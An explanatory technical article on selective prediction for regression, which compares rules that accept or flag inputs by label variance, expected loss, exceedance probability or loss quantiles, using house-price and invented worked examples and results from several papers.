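# Selective prediction for regression: accepting or flagging inputs by predicted loss quantiles or by variance

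## What does it mean for a regression model to accept or flag an input?

Selective prediction uses a rule to decide, for each input, whether to accept the model's prediction or flag the input. Accepted predictions are used directly, while flagged inputs go to a human expert, go to a model that uses more compute, or are held until more data is collected. Most research on selective prediction concerns classification, where the output is a category and the method is called "reject option", "abstention" or "selective classification". In regression, the output is a number, such as a price or a dose, and the decision depends on how far off that number is likely to be.

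The usual rule for regression flags inputs whose outcome has a high predicted variance. A newer rule predicts a high quantile of the model's error and accepts the input only if that quantile is small enough for the user. Both rules use the same few definitions.

### House prices with a tolerance of $70,000

In *Locus*, Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026) tested the newer rule on house sales from King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. They trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to predict a house's sale price from its recorded features. They then kept the model fixed. A fixed model used this way is called the *deployed predictor*, written g. The user accepts or flags its outputs without changing the model.

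Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, that a predictor g trained first and kept fixed while the reject rule is fitted cannot benefit from knowing which inputs the rule will remove. Training the two together would let g focus on the inputs the rule accepts. Fitting the rule afterwards, however, works with an existing model, which most people who want such a rule have.

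A model g predicts a price g(x) for a house with features x, and the house eventually sells for a price Y. The *realized loss* Z is the model's loss on that house once the sale price is known. Here it is the absolute error |g(X) − Y| in dollars, where X is the features of a house drawn at random, but it could also be squared error or a cost specific to the application. The *tolerance* τ is the largest loss the user finds acceptable, which Barreto and colleagues set at $70,000. The losses vary widely across the six example houses they print.

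| House | Predicted price | Sale price | Realized loss | Above $70,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,358,640 | $3,567,000 | $1,208,360 | yes |
| B | $1,648,520 | $2,200,000 | $551,480 | yes |
| C | $337,830 | $150,000 | $187,830 | yes |
| D | $217,850 | $215,000 | $2,850 | no |
| E | $208,040 | $219,950 | $11,910 | no |
| F | $306,030 | $319,000 | $12,970 | no |

The last three columns are empty when the user has to decide, because nobody knows the sale price yet. The user has only the features and the prediction, and computes from them a *score* that should be larger where the loss is likely to be larger. The user then accepts inputs with a score at or below a *threshold* and flags the rest. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) defines selective prediction in this general form and leaves the choice of score open. For many purposes, the score only has to rank the houses correctly,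 because the user can move the threshold until the result is suitable, whatever the score's units. If the score is in dollars, the user can also compare it directly with τ.

Two quantities describe how well a rule does. The *acceptance rate* is the share of inputs that the rule accepts. (The literature calls this "coverage", a word that has a different meaning in conformal prediction, a family of methods that put ranges around predictions.) The *residual error* is the error left among the accepted inputs, and there are two common ways of measuring it:

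- the mean loss, E[Z | accepted], which the literature calls "selective risk";
- the large-loss rate, P(Z > τ | accepted), which is the share of accepted inputs whose loss exceeds the tolerance.

If a rule accepts houses D, E and F, the acceptance rate is one half, the mean loss is about $9,200 and the large-loss rate is zero. Raising the threshold far enough to accept house C as well increases the acceptance rate to two thirds, the mean loss to about $53,900 and the large-loss rate to one in four. If the rule accepted house A instead of C, the large-loss rate would still be one in four, but the mean loss would be about $309,000. The large-loss rate doesn't measure how large the large errors are. The mean loss can be low even when one error is large. For C, D, E and F it is below $70,000, although one of the four predictions is off by more than twice that. The mean matters to a user whose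 costs grow in proportion to the error, while the rate matters to one who must redo every valuation that misses by more than $70,000.

*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) uses the same acceptance rate and mean loss for numerical forecasts, so these terms do not depend on the kind of regression. Each measure tells us little without the other. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a model is of little practical use if it nearly always predicts but with low accuracy, or if it is accurate but hardly ever predicts.

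### Why regression needs a stated tolerance

Almost every prediction of a continuous quantity is wrong by some amount, as is a predicted price of $306,030 for a house that sells at $319,000. A rule that flagged every wrong prediction would flag all six houses in the table. Under Hendrickx and colleagues' definition of a reject option, a model should abstain where its prediction deviates from the truth by more than a tolerance. That tolerance is usually zero for classification, where a label is either right or wrong, and above zero for regression, so that the model can accept predictions with small errors.

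Classification and regression losses also differ in scale. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right label a loss of 0, the expected loss of a prediction is its probability of being wrong, which lies between 0 and 1. Errors in price have units and no upper limit, and the data don't determine how large an error must be to be serious. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) attributes the special difficulty of regression to its infinite and continuous set of possible labels. One popular technique for classifiers adds "reject" to the list of classes and trains the model to choose it like any other, but regression has no list of classes to extend.

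Ideally the tolerance τ comes from the application, for instance from the size of error that would change a medical decision. Research benchmarks often have no user to ask, so in their comparison across 13 datasets, Barreto and colleagues set τ at the value that about 30% of the validation losses exceeded. This makes datasets with different units comparable and gives a simple baseline, since accepting every input yields a large-loss rate of roughly 30%. But a lender or a doctor would not choose a tolerance this way, because it depends on the predictor g and becomes stricter as g becomes more accurate.

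A loss can be large because of *label variance*, the spread of the true value Y among inputs with the same features. Two houses with identical records can sell for very different sums, perhaps because one has a damp cellar that the records omit, and no predictor using those records could get both right. A loss can also be large because of *misfit*, the gap between g(x) and the true average of Y at x. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship will have misfit in places, even where prices hardly vary at a given x. Hendrickx and colleagues group these two causes as grounds for "ambiguity rejection" and treat separately inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, which call for "novelty rejection". The realized loss reflects all of these causes, but a given score may reflect only one.

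### Three ways to state the problem

A tolerance defines which errors matter, but not how many inputs to flag. Users can determine that number in three ways.

The user can set a fixed penalty c for each flagged input, in the same units as the loss, and ask for the rule that minimizes the sum of losses on accepted inputs and penalties for flags. If a manual valuation is as undesirable as a $20,000 error, the rule accepts a house whose *expected loss*, the mean of Z given its features, is $12,000, and flags one whose expected loss is $35,000. The penalty is often hard to choose. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) mentions applications in which errors and rejections have different physical units. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) describes the same difficulty with squared error. In the house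 example, the penalty would then be in squared dollars, and one equivalent to a $70,000 error would be 4.9 billion squared dollars. The paper's main objection is that fixing the penalty controls neither the error nor the share of flagged inputs, which can be arbitrarily large.

**A fixed share of flagged inputs.** An office that can value 30 houses in every 100 by hand may want to flag the 30 riskiest. The user fixes the acceptance rate at 70% and asks for the lowest residual error at that rate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses "selective prediction" only for methods that control the acceptance rate and calls the cost-based kind "learning to reject", though many authors use the terms loosely. The threshold is the score that 30% of inputs exceed, so finding it requires a collection of houses to score but no sale prices. Denis and colleagues use a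 separate unlabelled dataset for this step and show that the gap between the intended and actual share of flags shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of that dataset's size. Fixing the acceptance rate doesn't limit the losses on accepted houses, so the 70 accepted may include many with large losses if the market is hard to predict.

The user can set a tolerance for the loss and a limit on how often accepted predictions may exceed it, and the rule then accepts as many inputs as it can within that limit. For example, at most 10% of accepted houses may have a loss above $70,000. This suits someone who is responsible for the accepted predictions. However, if every identifiable group of houses exceeds $70,000 in loss more than 10% of the time, the only way to meet the limit is to flag every house.

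Franc and colleagues proved that one form of rule is optimal for the cost version, the budget version and a version with a ceiling on the mean loss. The rule accepts inputs whose expected loss is below a threshold, flags those above it, and may decide at random for inputs exactly at it. Only the threshold differs between versions. In the cost version, it equals the cost. Under a ceiling on the mean loss, it is usually higher than the ceiling, because inputs with low expected loss bring down the mean. If the ceiling is $20,000, for example, a house with an expected loss of $5,000 offsets one with an expected loss of $35,000. A limit on the large-loss rate is also a ceiling on a mean loss if every loss above τ counts as 1 and every other loss as 0. The proof assumes a finite set of labels, so it does not by itself cover price prediction.

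### Quantiles, calibration sets and exchangeability

The possible losses at an input can also be summarized by a quantile instead of an expected value. The *loss quantile* at level α is the value that the loss Z exceeds with probability α given the features. With α = 10%, about one in ten errors would exceed the loss quantile over many sales of houses with the same records. If the quantile is $50,000 and a user tolerates errors up to $70,000, the probability of an unacceptable error on such a house, called the *exceedance probability*, is at most 10%.

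Nobody observes many sales of identical houses, so a rule has to estimate these quantities from past errors. Errors on the training data are a poor guide because g was chosen to fit those houses. The rule instead uses a *calibration set*, which is labelled data that played no part in training g. Each house in it has both a prediction and a sale price, so the realized loss can be computed. Barreto and colleagues use 40% of their data for calibration, which is a lot to withhold from training. Another 40% goes to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing.

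Past errors are informative about a new house only if it is comparable to the earlier houses. The usual assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging population, which Barreto and colleagues assume, are exchangeable. Sales from before and after a collapse in prices violate this assumption, because a sale's position in the sequence would be informative about its price.

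Suppose there are 99 calibration houses and one new house, and no two losses are equal. If all 100 houses are exchangeable, the new house's loss is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks from smallest to largest. The probability that it exceeds the 90th smallest calibration loss is therefore exactly 10%. This result requires no theory of house prices, and it holds even if g is a bad model. But the method gives the same dollar figure for every house, so it describes risk across the population and doesn't distinguish house C from house D. An accept-or-flag rule therefore also needs a score that varies with the features.

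### From Chow's reject option to selective regression

C. K. Chow introduced the reject option in pattern recognition in 1957 and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow assigns a loss of zero to a correct label, one to a wrong label and c to a rejection. If the most probable class has probability p, predicting it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the best policy is to predict when p is at least 1 − c and to reject otherwise. With c = 0.1, the system predicts only when p is at least 0.9. The 1970 paper also derived a general relation for computing the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. This works because the inputs newly rejected when the threshold tightens slightly are those whose chance of error is right at the threshold. The relation assumes that the class probabilities are correct, which is a strong assumption for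 a trained model.

Four decades of work on classifiers followed. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" and focused on the trade-off between acceptance rate and error on accepted inputs. Two years later they turned to regression and found that earlier work had mentioned the reject option only "scarcely and anecdotally".

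*Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function*, by El-Yaniv and Wiener, presents a method that rejects inputs on which well-fitting functions disagree, and works it out in full for linear regression. The method starts from a family of candidate functions, such as all linear ones, and picks the one with the smallest training error. It then considers every other function in the family that fits the training data nearly as well. If all of these agree with the chosen function at x to within a margin ε, the method accepts x, and otherwise it rejects x. Under certain conditions, and with high probability, every accepted prediction is within ε of the prediction of the best function in the family. As the training set grows, the share of accepted inputs approaches 100%.

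That is a strong guarantee for individual inputs, but it compares predictions with the best function in the family, not with the sale price. If the best linear function undervalues waterfront houses by $200,000, the rule can accept a waterfront house without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also does not account for label variance. More data removes doubt about which linear function is best, so the rule ends up accepting nearly every input, even though identical houses still sell for different prices. Denis and colleagues later measured the error against the outcome itself. They showed that, for squared error and a fixed budget of rejections, the optimal procedure predicts the true conditional mean of Y and accepts the inputs with the lowest label variance.

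## When is variance the right quantity to threshold?

The usual justification for flagging high-variance inputs is a result of Denis and colleagues, which is easiest to prove when each flag has a fixed penalty λ instead of a fixed budget. The loss is then λ for a flagged input and the squared error of the prediction for an accepted one. The best predictor is again the conditional mean of Y, m(x), and the best rule accepts x when the label variance v(x) is at most λ.

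The proof takes one input at a time. Flagging x costs λ, and predicting some number f(x) costs on average

E[(Y − f(x))² | x] = (f(x) − m(x))² + v(x).

The error Y − f(x) is the sum of Y − m(x) and m(x) − f(x). When we square this sum and average at x, the cross term vanishes because Y − m(x) has mean zero there, which leaves an expected loss of v(x) + (m(x) − f(x))². The best prediction is therefore f(x) = m(x), with expected loss v(x), so accepting is at least as good as flagging exactly when v(x) ≤ λ. Making the better choice at every input also minimizes the average loss over all inputs.

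If a flag is as bad as a $20,000 error, the rule accepts a house when the prices of houses with identical records have a standard deviation of at most $20,000. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) let the cost of a flag vary with the input, as it would if a valuer had to travel further to some houses. The proof still works with λ replaced by the cost at x.

The result depends on two conditions: the loss is squared error, and the predictor equals the conditional mean.

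### Losses other than squared error

Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, use a different loss, the continuous ranked probability score. Their model predicts a whole probability distribution for Y, and the score is lower when that distribution puts more of its weight near the observed value. The best rule still thresholds a measure of spread, but instead of variance it uses the integral of F(u)(1 − F(u)) over all values u, where F(u) is the probability that Y is at most u. They call this integral the entropy. For normal distributions it is proportional to the standard deviation, so it ranks inputs in the same order as variance.

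For other distributions the two rankings can differ. Suppose houses of type P sell for $380,000 or $420,000 with equal probability. Houses of type Q sell for $400,000 in 99% of cases and for $150,000 in the 1% where a survey finds a structural fault. The label variance is 400 million squared dollars for P and about 619 million for Q, so a variance rule flags Q first. The entropy is $10,000 for P and about $2,500 for Q, so Dombry and Zaoui's rule flags P first. Expected absolute error under the best prediction for each type gives the same order as entropy, at $20,000 for P and $2,500 for Q. Squaring gives the rare $250,000 shortfall much more weight, which may or may not reflect how much such errors matter to the user. A user with an error tolerance could also threshold the exceedance probability or the loss quantile.

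### A fixed predictor with misfit

The second condition fails more often, because a deployed predictor g rarely equals the conditional mean m. It may have been trained on too little data or chosen from too simple a family of functions. The expected squared loss of accepting x is the label variance plus the squared misfit (g(x) − m(x))², which cannot be removed once g is fixed. The best rule compares this sum with λ. This point is central to the analysis in *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

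Suppose that a flag is as bad as a $70,000 error and that the market has three kinds of houses, with these invented figures:

| Houses | Misfit | Label standard deviation | Square root of expected squared loss | Threshold on label variance | Threshold on expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New estates | $5,000 | $20,000 | $20,600 | accept | accept |
| Waterfront | $200,000 | $30,000 | $202,200 | accept | flag |
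| Old, with unrecorded repairs | $10,000 | $80,000 | $80,600 | flag | flag |

The variance rule accepts the waterfront houses because their prices are predictable, even though g predicts them badly. With a fixed λ and a known label variance, the rule can only make mistakes of this kind. The sum is never smaller than v(x), so any input the rule flags should be flagged. When the number of flags is fixed instead, the rule can also flag the wrong inputs. If the three groups are the same size and the office can value only one of them by hand, the rule flags the old houses and accepts the waterfront ones, which have much larger losses.

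Label variance is still a good score if misfit is small everywhere or tends to be large where label variance is large. Neither condition is safe to assume for a model that someone else trained.

### Training the predictor and the rule together

Training g and the rule together lets g be fitted mainly to accepted inputs, but Li and colleagues prove that this training can get stuck. A flagged input adds λ to the loss whatever g predicts there, so improving g on that input doesn't lower the loss. Some flagged inputs may have low label variance, and accepting them would add little loss if g were better.

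The construction starts with a predictor g that is too high by 2√λ wherever the label variance is at most λ, and correct everywhere else. With λ set to match a $20,000 error, g overvalues every predictable house (one with variance at most λ) by $40,000. Accepting any house then costs at least λ, so the best rule flags all of them. If training changes g by no more than $20,000 anywhere, g still overvalues the predictable houses by at least $20,000, and accepting them still costs at least λ. Small changes to g and the rule therefore can't reduce the total cost, although a much better solution exists.

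Methods that alternate between improving g and improving the rule can get stuck in a similar way. If g is badly wrong in one region, the rule flags that region. The next update of g then leaves that region out, so g stays wrong there and the rule keeps flagging it.

These existence proofs show that bad solutions are possible for very flexible models, but not how often training ends up in one. Cheng and colleagues, however, describe a similar problem in practice. They train g together with a second model that decides whether to accept an input, and they replace the yes-or-no decision with smooth weights so that ordinary optimization works. Early in training, g is poor everywhere, so the second model can quickly learn to flag everything, and the training signal for g then vanishes. Their remedy, "Slow-Start", trains g alone before training both models together. On a dataset of face photographs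 labelled by age, they trained g alone for the first 40 of 100 passes through the data.

Li and colleagues separate the two tasks completely:

1. Train g on all the training data with ordinary squared error, ignoring the option to flag.
2. Compute the realized losses of g on held-out data, estimate the expected loss at x from the losses of similar inputs, and accept x if the estimate is at most λ.

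Step 1 is justified because m(x) is the best predictor under any rule. Training can ignore the rule if the family of candidate predictors contains m, but otherwise joint training can do better. Li and colleagues reproduce a classification example in which the most accurate linear classifier gets 24 of 35 points right and must pass 20 points to a human for the team to get 34 right. Another linear classifier gets only 21 right, but its errors are easier to separate from its correct predictions, so the team gets 34 right after it passes on 15. They argue that a richer family of models removes the conflict.

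They also bound the cost of the two-step method. Compared with the best possible predictor and rule, its extra cost is at most

E[(g(X) − m(X))²] + E|R̂(X) − R(X)|,

where R(x) is the expected squared loss of g at x and R̂(x) is the estimate. The first term is the average squared misfit, and the second is the average error in estimating the expected loss. A perfect estimate makes the second term zero but leaves the first, because a rule can flag badly predicted inputs but cannot correct them.

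Neither joint nor separate training was clearly better in the experiments. Li and colleagues compared their approach with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns to predict and select at the same time, on eight small public datasets. When about 30% of inputs could be flagged, a separately trained network with a linear model of its losses had a mean squared error of 6.9 on accepted inputs in the Parkinson's disease data, against 12.1 for SelectiveNet. On the airfoil data, which are measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections in a wind tunnel, SelectiveNet had the lower error, 4.9 against 6.6.

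Cheng and colleagues compared their joint method with a variance rule built from neural networks, at nearly equal flagging rates. Joint training had the lower mean loss on accepted inputs in 16 of 17 settings across four datasets. Many of the gaps were small relative to the variation between random splits. On the Boston housing data with about 45% flagged, for example, the mean loss was 7.4 for joint training and 9.8 for the variance rule, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.8. Li and colleagues also argue that two of the joint method's main theorems hold only if the chosen model families contain the best predictor and the best rule, and that Cheng and colleagues leave out this condition.

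Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Calibrating Conditional Risk* that estimating the expected loss in step 2 is an ordinary regression problem in which the label is the realized loss of g. At each x, the realized loss is a noisy observation whose mean is the expected loss. They tested all 16 combinations of four kinds of predictor and four kinds of loss model, using 50% of the data to train the predictor and 40% to train the loss model.

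A better loss model usually lowered the total cost of errors and flags. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, with a linear predictor and λ = 2, replacing a linear loss model with a random forest reduced the cost from 2.17 to 1.29. Replacing the predictor with a random forest as well reduced it to 0.32. With the random forest predictor, costs ranged only from 0.32 to 0.34 across all four loss models.

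Vasilyev and colleagues also report that a neural network with a random-forest loss model matched or beat the method of Li and colleagues in 30 of 32 settings. This comparison is weaker than it looks. For the energy data at λ = 2, Vasilyev and colleagues list a cost of 1.60 for the older method, but Li and colleagues had reported 1.13, which is lower than the new method's 1.32. On the concrete-strength data, the new method's cost equals λ to two decimals at all four values tested, which is the same cost as flagging every input.

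### Four quantities called "variance"

Someone who flags inputs with "high predictive variance" may be using any of four quantities, and they respond differently to misfit.

| Quantity | What it measures | Does it include the misfit of g? |
|---|---|---|
| Label variance | Spread of Y among inputs with the same features | No |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of the predictions of several trained models | Only where the models err in different directions |
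| Variance output of a Gaussian network | A network's own estimate of the spread of Y around its predicted mean | Yes, if g is that network's mean and the estimate is accurate on new data |
| Regression on squared residuals | Average squared error of g on inputs similar to x | Yes, if the residuals come from data not used to train g |

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained separately on the same task, often from different random starting points. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that if each member outputs a mean and a variance, the average of the variances estimates the noise in the data, and the variance of the means measures disagreement. The two add up to the total variance of the ensemble's prediction. Disagreement, which many users take as a sign of what the model has not learned, can be small even when the ensemble is wrong, for example if all the members are linear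 and the true relationship is curved.

Disagreement also depends on how the members were trained. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyzes this for linear models with more parameters than data points. When training starts from random weights with standard deviation a, the variance of the members' predictions at any new input is proportional to a². A developer can therefore make disagreement as large or small as they like by changing a, without changing the data. In this linear case, changing a multiplies every input's score by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs stays the same, but a still matters when a user compares the score with λ or adds it to an estimate of label variance.

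A *Gaussian network* has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance s(x). Training minimizes the average of ½ log s(x) + (Y − μ(x))² / 2s(x), which penalizes both large errors with a small stated variance and a needlessly large stated variance. For a given μ(x), setting the derivative with respect to s(x) to zero gives

s(x) = E[(Y − μ(x))² | x].

This is the expected squared loss of the network's mean prediction, so it includes the network's misfit. In an experiment in *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimates, an ensemble with biased mean predictions overestimated the noise in artificial data that had almost none, while disagreement between its members stayed low. The paper treats this as a failure because its aim is to separate noise in the data from uncertainty about the model. But the inflated estimate helps a user who only wants to know whether to accept a prediction,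 because it is high where the errors are large.

A network that overfits its training data makes small errors there, so it learns a variance that is too low for new inputs. If g is a different model, such as an existing random forest, the network's variance describes the network's errors rather than g's.

A regression on squared residuals avoids the second problem because it uses the errors of g directly. Denis and colleagues use this method in practice, though they call the result variance. Their nearest-neighbour version averages the squared residuals of the k labelled inputs closest to x. If g was not fitted to those inputs, the average estimates the squared misfit plus the label variance, which is the expected loss. Residuals from the training data are usually too small. In the extreme case where g is a nearest-neighbour predictor with k = 1, each training house is its own nearest neighbour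 and has a residual of zero, so every house gets a score of zero. Denis and colleagues fit the predictor and the variance function on the same labelled data, so their scores can be too small, especially with very flexible models. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using held-out losses.

How much the newer rule differs from the older one depends on which variance score is used. Barreto and colleagues say their method differs from variance thresholds because it targets the realized loss of the deployed predictor, g. That makes it very different from thresholding label variance or ensemble disagreement. But a regression on held-out squared residuals also learns from g's realized losses. Their method differs from that score in predicting an upper quantile instead of a mean, and in its calibration.

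### The variance rule on two datasets

Denis and colleagues tested their rule on two public datasets. One contains the toxicity to fish of 546 chemicals, each described by eight features. The other is the airfoil data, which has 1,503 noise measurements between 103 and 140 decibels, each with five features. They fitted the predictor and the variance function on half of each dataset, set the threshold on 20% without using its labels, and tested on the remaining 30%. They repeated this over 100 random splits with three kinds of model: random forests, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, which fit a smooth function while ignoring small errors.

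On the airfoil data, the mean squared error on accepted inputs fell as the rule flagged more of them:

| Share flagged | Support vector machine | Random forest | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.81 | 14.40 | 35.40 |
| 20% | 8.27 | 10.26 | 31.13 |
| 50% | 5.15 | 7.22 | 22.42 |
| 80% | 2.60 | 4.00 | 17.27 |

Flagging half of the inputs roughly halved the random forest's error. The nearest-neighbour model improved less, and even with 80% of inputs flagged, its error was higher than that of the support vector machine with none flagged. On this task, switching to a better predictor could therefore reduce error more than flagging most of the inputs.

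The toxicity data were an exception. The support vector machine's error fell from 1.38 with nothing flagged to 0.91 with half flagged, then rose to 1.01 with 80% flagged. If the score had ranked the chemicals correctly, the 20% left unflagged would have had the lowest error. Denis and colleagues suspected that the variance was poorly estimated. They kept the support vector machine for the predictions but estimated the variance with a random forest, and the error then fell as they flagged more chemicals. The best model for predicting Y is therefore not always the best for predicting the size of the errors, and a user can choose the two models separately.

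In both datasets, the average share of flagged inputs was within about one percentage point of the target. This was true even for the support vector machine whose ranking was poor, so hitting the target share is not evidence that a rule flags the right inputs.

### Allowing for error in the variance estimate

Denis and colleagues also bounded how much worse their nearest-neighbour rule can perform than the best possible rule. The bound has separate terms for errors in the predicted mean, the estimated variance and the threshold. With n labelled examples and d features, the term for the mean shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)). With five features, halving that term takes about 11 times as much labelled data. The bound describes an average over all inputs, so the estimates may be much worse in regions with few examples.

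Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, make the rule stricter in such regions. The ordinary rule accepts x if the estimated variance is at most λ. Noskov and colleagues start from the assumption that the true variance is at least λ, and accept x only if a statistical test rejects that assumption. The user chooses β, the approximate probability of accepting an input whose true variance is exactly λ. They estimate the variance from the labels of nearby training points. If the estimate gives equal weight to k neighbours, the test accepts x when

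estimated variance ≤ λ(1 − z√(2/k)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability β. For β = 5%, z is about 1.645.

Suppose λ again matches a $70,000 error. The rule accepts a house with 100 comparable sales nearby only if its estimated standard deviation is at most about $61,300. With 20 comparable sales, the limit is about $48,500. With five or fewer, the right-hand side is negative, so the rule flags the house whatever the estimate. Setting β to 50% makes z zero and recovers the ordinary rule. The formula relies on a large-sample approximation, so the exact limits are unreliable when k is small, but the limit correctly becomes stricter as k falls.

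A stricter rule also flags more inputs that it should have accepted. Noskov and colleagues say their test assumes it is safer to reject a good prediction than to accept a bad one. In simulations with known variances, a small β reduced the extra loss where the true variance was above λ and increased it where it was below λ.

They also tested the rule on the airfoil data, split so that some test inputs lay where training data were sparse. They sorted the measurements by the angle of the wing section, put the lowest 70% in one part and the rest in the other, and moved a random fifth of each part to the other. Stricter settings of the rule gave a lower mean squared error than the ordinary rule at the same acceptance rate, but could not reach high acceptance rates because they flag every input with too few neighbours. The method also beat the ordinary rule on a dataset of 8,192 records of computer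 activity, most clearly when it measured similarity with features learned by a neural network.

The test estimates the spread of labels near x without using the predictions of a separate model g, so it does not account for misfit.

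## Should inputs be ranked by mean loss, a loss quantile or the chance of exceeding the tolerance?

The best score depends on which error the user wants to keep low. At a fixed acceptance rate, ranking inputs by expected loss gives the lowest mean loss among accepted inputs, while ranking them by exceedance probability gives the smallest share of accepted inputs whose loss exceeds the tolerance τ. Comparing a loss quantile with τ leads to the same decisions as using the exceedance probability. However, the two scores can rank inputs differently, so their decisions can differ if the user moves the quantile's cutoff away from τ.

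### The exchange argument

Suppose an office accepts 70% of houses. One group of accepted houses has an expected loss of $50,000, and an equally large group of flagged houses has an expected loss of $30,000. If the office flags the first group and accepts the second instead, it still accepts 70% of houses, but at a lower mean loss. If each group contains 7% of all houses, a tenth of the number accepted, the mean loss falls by a tenth of the $20,000 difference, or $2,000.

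A rule can't be the best one if it accepts an input with a higher expected loss than one it flags, because swapping the two would improve it. A threshold on expected loss leaves no such swap available, since no input it accepts has a higher expected loss than any input it flags.

The same argument works for the large-loss rate, which is a mean loss if every loss above τ counts as 1 and every other loss as 0. The expected loss at x is then the probability that the loss exceeds τ, so the best rule accepts the inputs where this probability is lowest.

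Franc and colleagues' proof for finite label sets holds for any fixed predictor, however poor. The swap uses only the expected loss at each input, so it also works for continuous targets such as prices. Li and colleagues give the squared-error version for regression.

Franc and colleagues call any score that orders inputs by expected loss a "proper uncertainty score", whatever its units. One of their two training methods is designed to learn only this order, without estimating the loss at each input. It trains the score to reduce an approximation of the mean loss among accepted inputs, averaged over all acceptance rates.

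### Three inputs and a tolerance of 3

A small invented example shows how far the rankings can differ. The loss is absolute error, the tolerance τ is 3, and there are three equally common kinds of input:

- Input A has no misfit, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.
- Input B has a misfit of 2.5 and normal label noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so g is off by roughly 2.5 almost every time.
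- Input C has an error of size 0.5 with probability 95% and of size 20 with probability 5%. Either sign is equally likely, so it has no misfit.

At C, no value has exactly a 10% chance of being exceeded, so the loss quantile needs a more careful definition. It is the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. The loss at C exceeds 0.5 only 5% of the time but always exceeds any smaller value, so the quantile at α = 10% is 0.5.

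| Input | Label variance | Expected squared loss | Expected absolute loss | Exceedance probability | Loss quantile, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1.60 | 13.4% | 3.29 |
| B | 0.25 | 6.5 | 2.50 | 15.9% | 3.14 |
| C | 20.2 | 20.2 | 1.48 | 5% | 0.5 |

B's expected squared loss is the squared misfit of 6.25 plus the label variance of 0.25. Its error exceeds 3 when the noise is more than one standard deviation above its mean, which happens 15.9% of the time. A's error exceeds 3 when the noise is more than 1.5 standard deviations from zero in either direction.

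Label variance ranks the inputs B, A, C from safest to riskiest, and expected squared loss ranks them A, B, C. Expected absolute loss and exceedance probability both give C, A, B, while the loss quantile gives C, B, A.

Ranking by label variance favours B because label variance does not include the model's misfit. A user who accepts only the kind of input with the lower label variance gets a mean squared loss of 6.5 and a large-loss rate of 15.9%. Accepting A instead would lower both. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the same problem by fitting a straight line and a nearest-neighbour model to the same simulated data. The standard deviation of the labels is the same for both models, but the loss quantile is high where the straight line misses the curve, even if the labels vary little there.

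C counts as low-risk under the loss quantile, although it has the largest errors. If its rare error were 2,000 instead of 20, the loss quantile would still be 0.5 and the exceedance probability would still be 5%, but the expected absolute loss would rise from 1.48 to about 100. A smaller α can reveal the rare error. At α = 4%, the loss quantile is 20 for C, about 4.1 for A and about 3.4 for B, so C becomes the riskiest input. But an error that happens once in a hundred cases would still not affect the quantile at that level.

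Expected absolute loss also ranks C first, but only narrowly. C would fall behind A if the rare error were larger than about 22.4. Expected squared loss ranks C last, so the order by "mean loss" depends on which loss the user chooses.

Real models can have very long error tails. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) compares neural networks that stand in for slow simulations of chemical reactions. On one dataset, 99% of a fully connected network's errors were within 1.74 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 55, but its largest error was 14.5 orders of magnitude. A competing network had a higher 99th percentile, 3.43 orders of magnitude, but a slightly smaller maximum, 14.2. Which network ranks better therefore depends on whether they are compared by 99th percentile or by maximum error.

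### A loss quantile compared with τ

The newer rule accepts x if the loss quantile q(x) at level α is at most τ, or equivalently, if the probability that the loss exceeds τ is at most α.

1. Suppose q(x) ≤ τ. A loss above τ is then also above q(x), and the probability of a loss above q(x) is at most α. The exceedance probability is therefore at most α.
2. Suppose instead that the exceedance probability is at most α. Then τ is one of the values that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. Since q(x) is the smallest such value, q(x) ≤ τ.

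With α = 10%, both versions of the rule accept C and flag A and B. The proof holds for errors of any shape, but it uses the true loss quantile, which a user can only estimate. Barreto and colleagues show that their calibrated estimate leads to the same rule in the limit of a large calibration set, if the estimate converges to the true quantile and the loss has a continuous distribution. The exception is an input whose true quantile is exactly τ, where even a tiny estimation error can change the decision.

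The match no longer holds if the user keeps α fixed and moves the threshold. By the same proof, accepting inputs whose loss quantile is at most 3.2 means accepting those with at most an α chance of a loss above 3.2. By the exchange argument, this rule is best for keeping losses above 3.2 rare, but it may not be best for keeping losses above the user's tolerance of 3 rare.

Suppose the user wants to accept two of the three kinds of input. There are two ways to relax the rule:

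| What the user changes | Accepted inputs | Large-loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the threshold from 3 to 3.2, with α still 10% | B and C | 10.4% |
| Raises α from 10% to 14%, with the threshold still 3 | A and C | 9.2% |

Raising the threshold accepts B before A because B's errors seldom go far beyond 3. But B's errors exceed 3 more often than A's, so accepting B first gives a higher large-loss rate. Fixing the threshold at τ and adjusting α instead always accepts inputs in order of exceedance probability, lowest first, so with true quantiles it gives the lowest possible large-loss rate at every acceptance rate.

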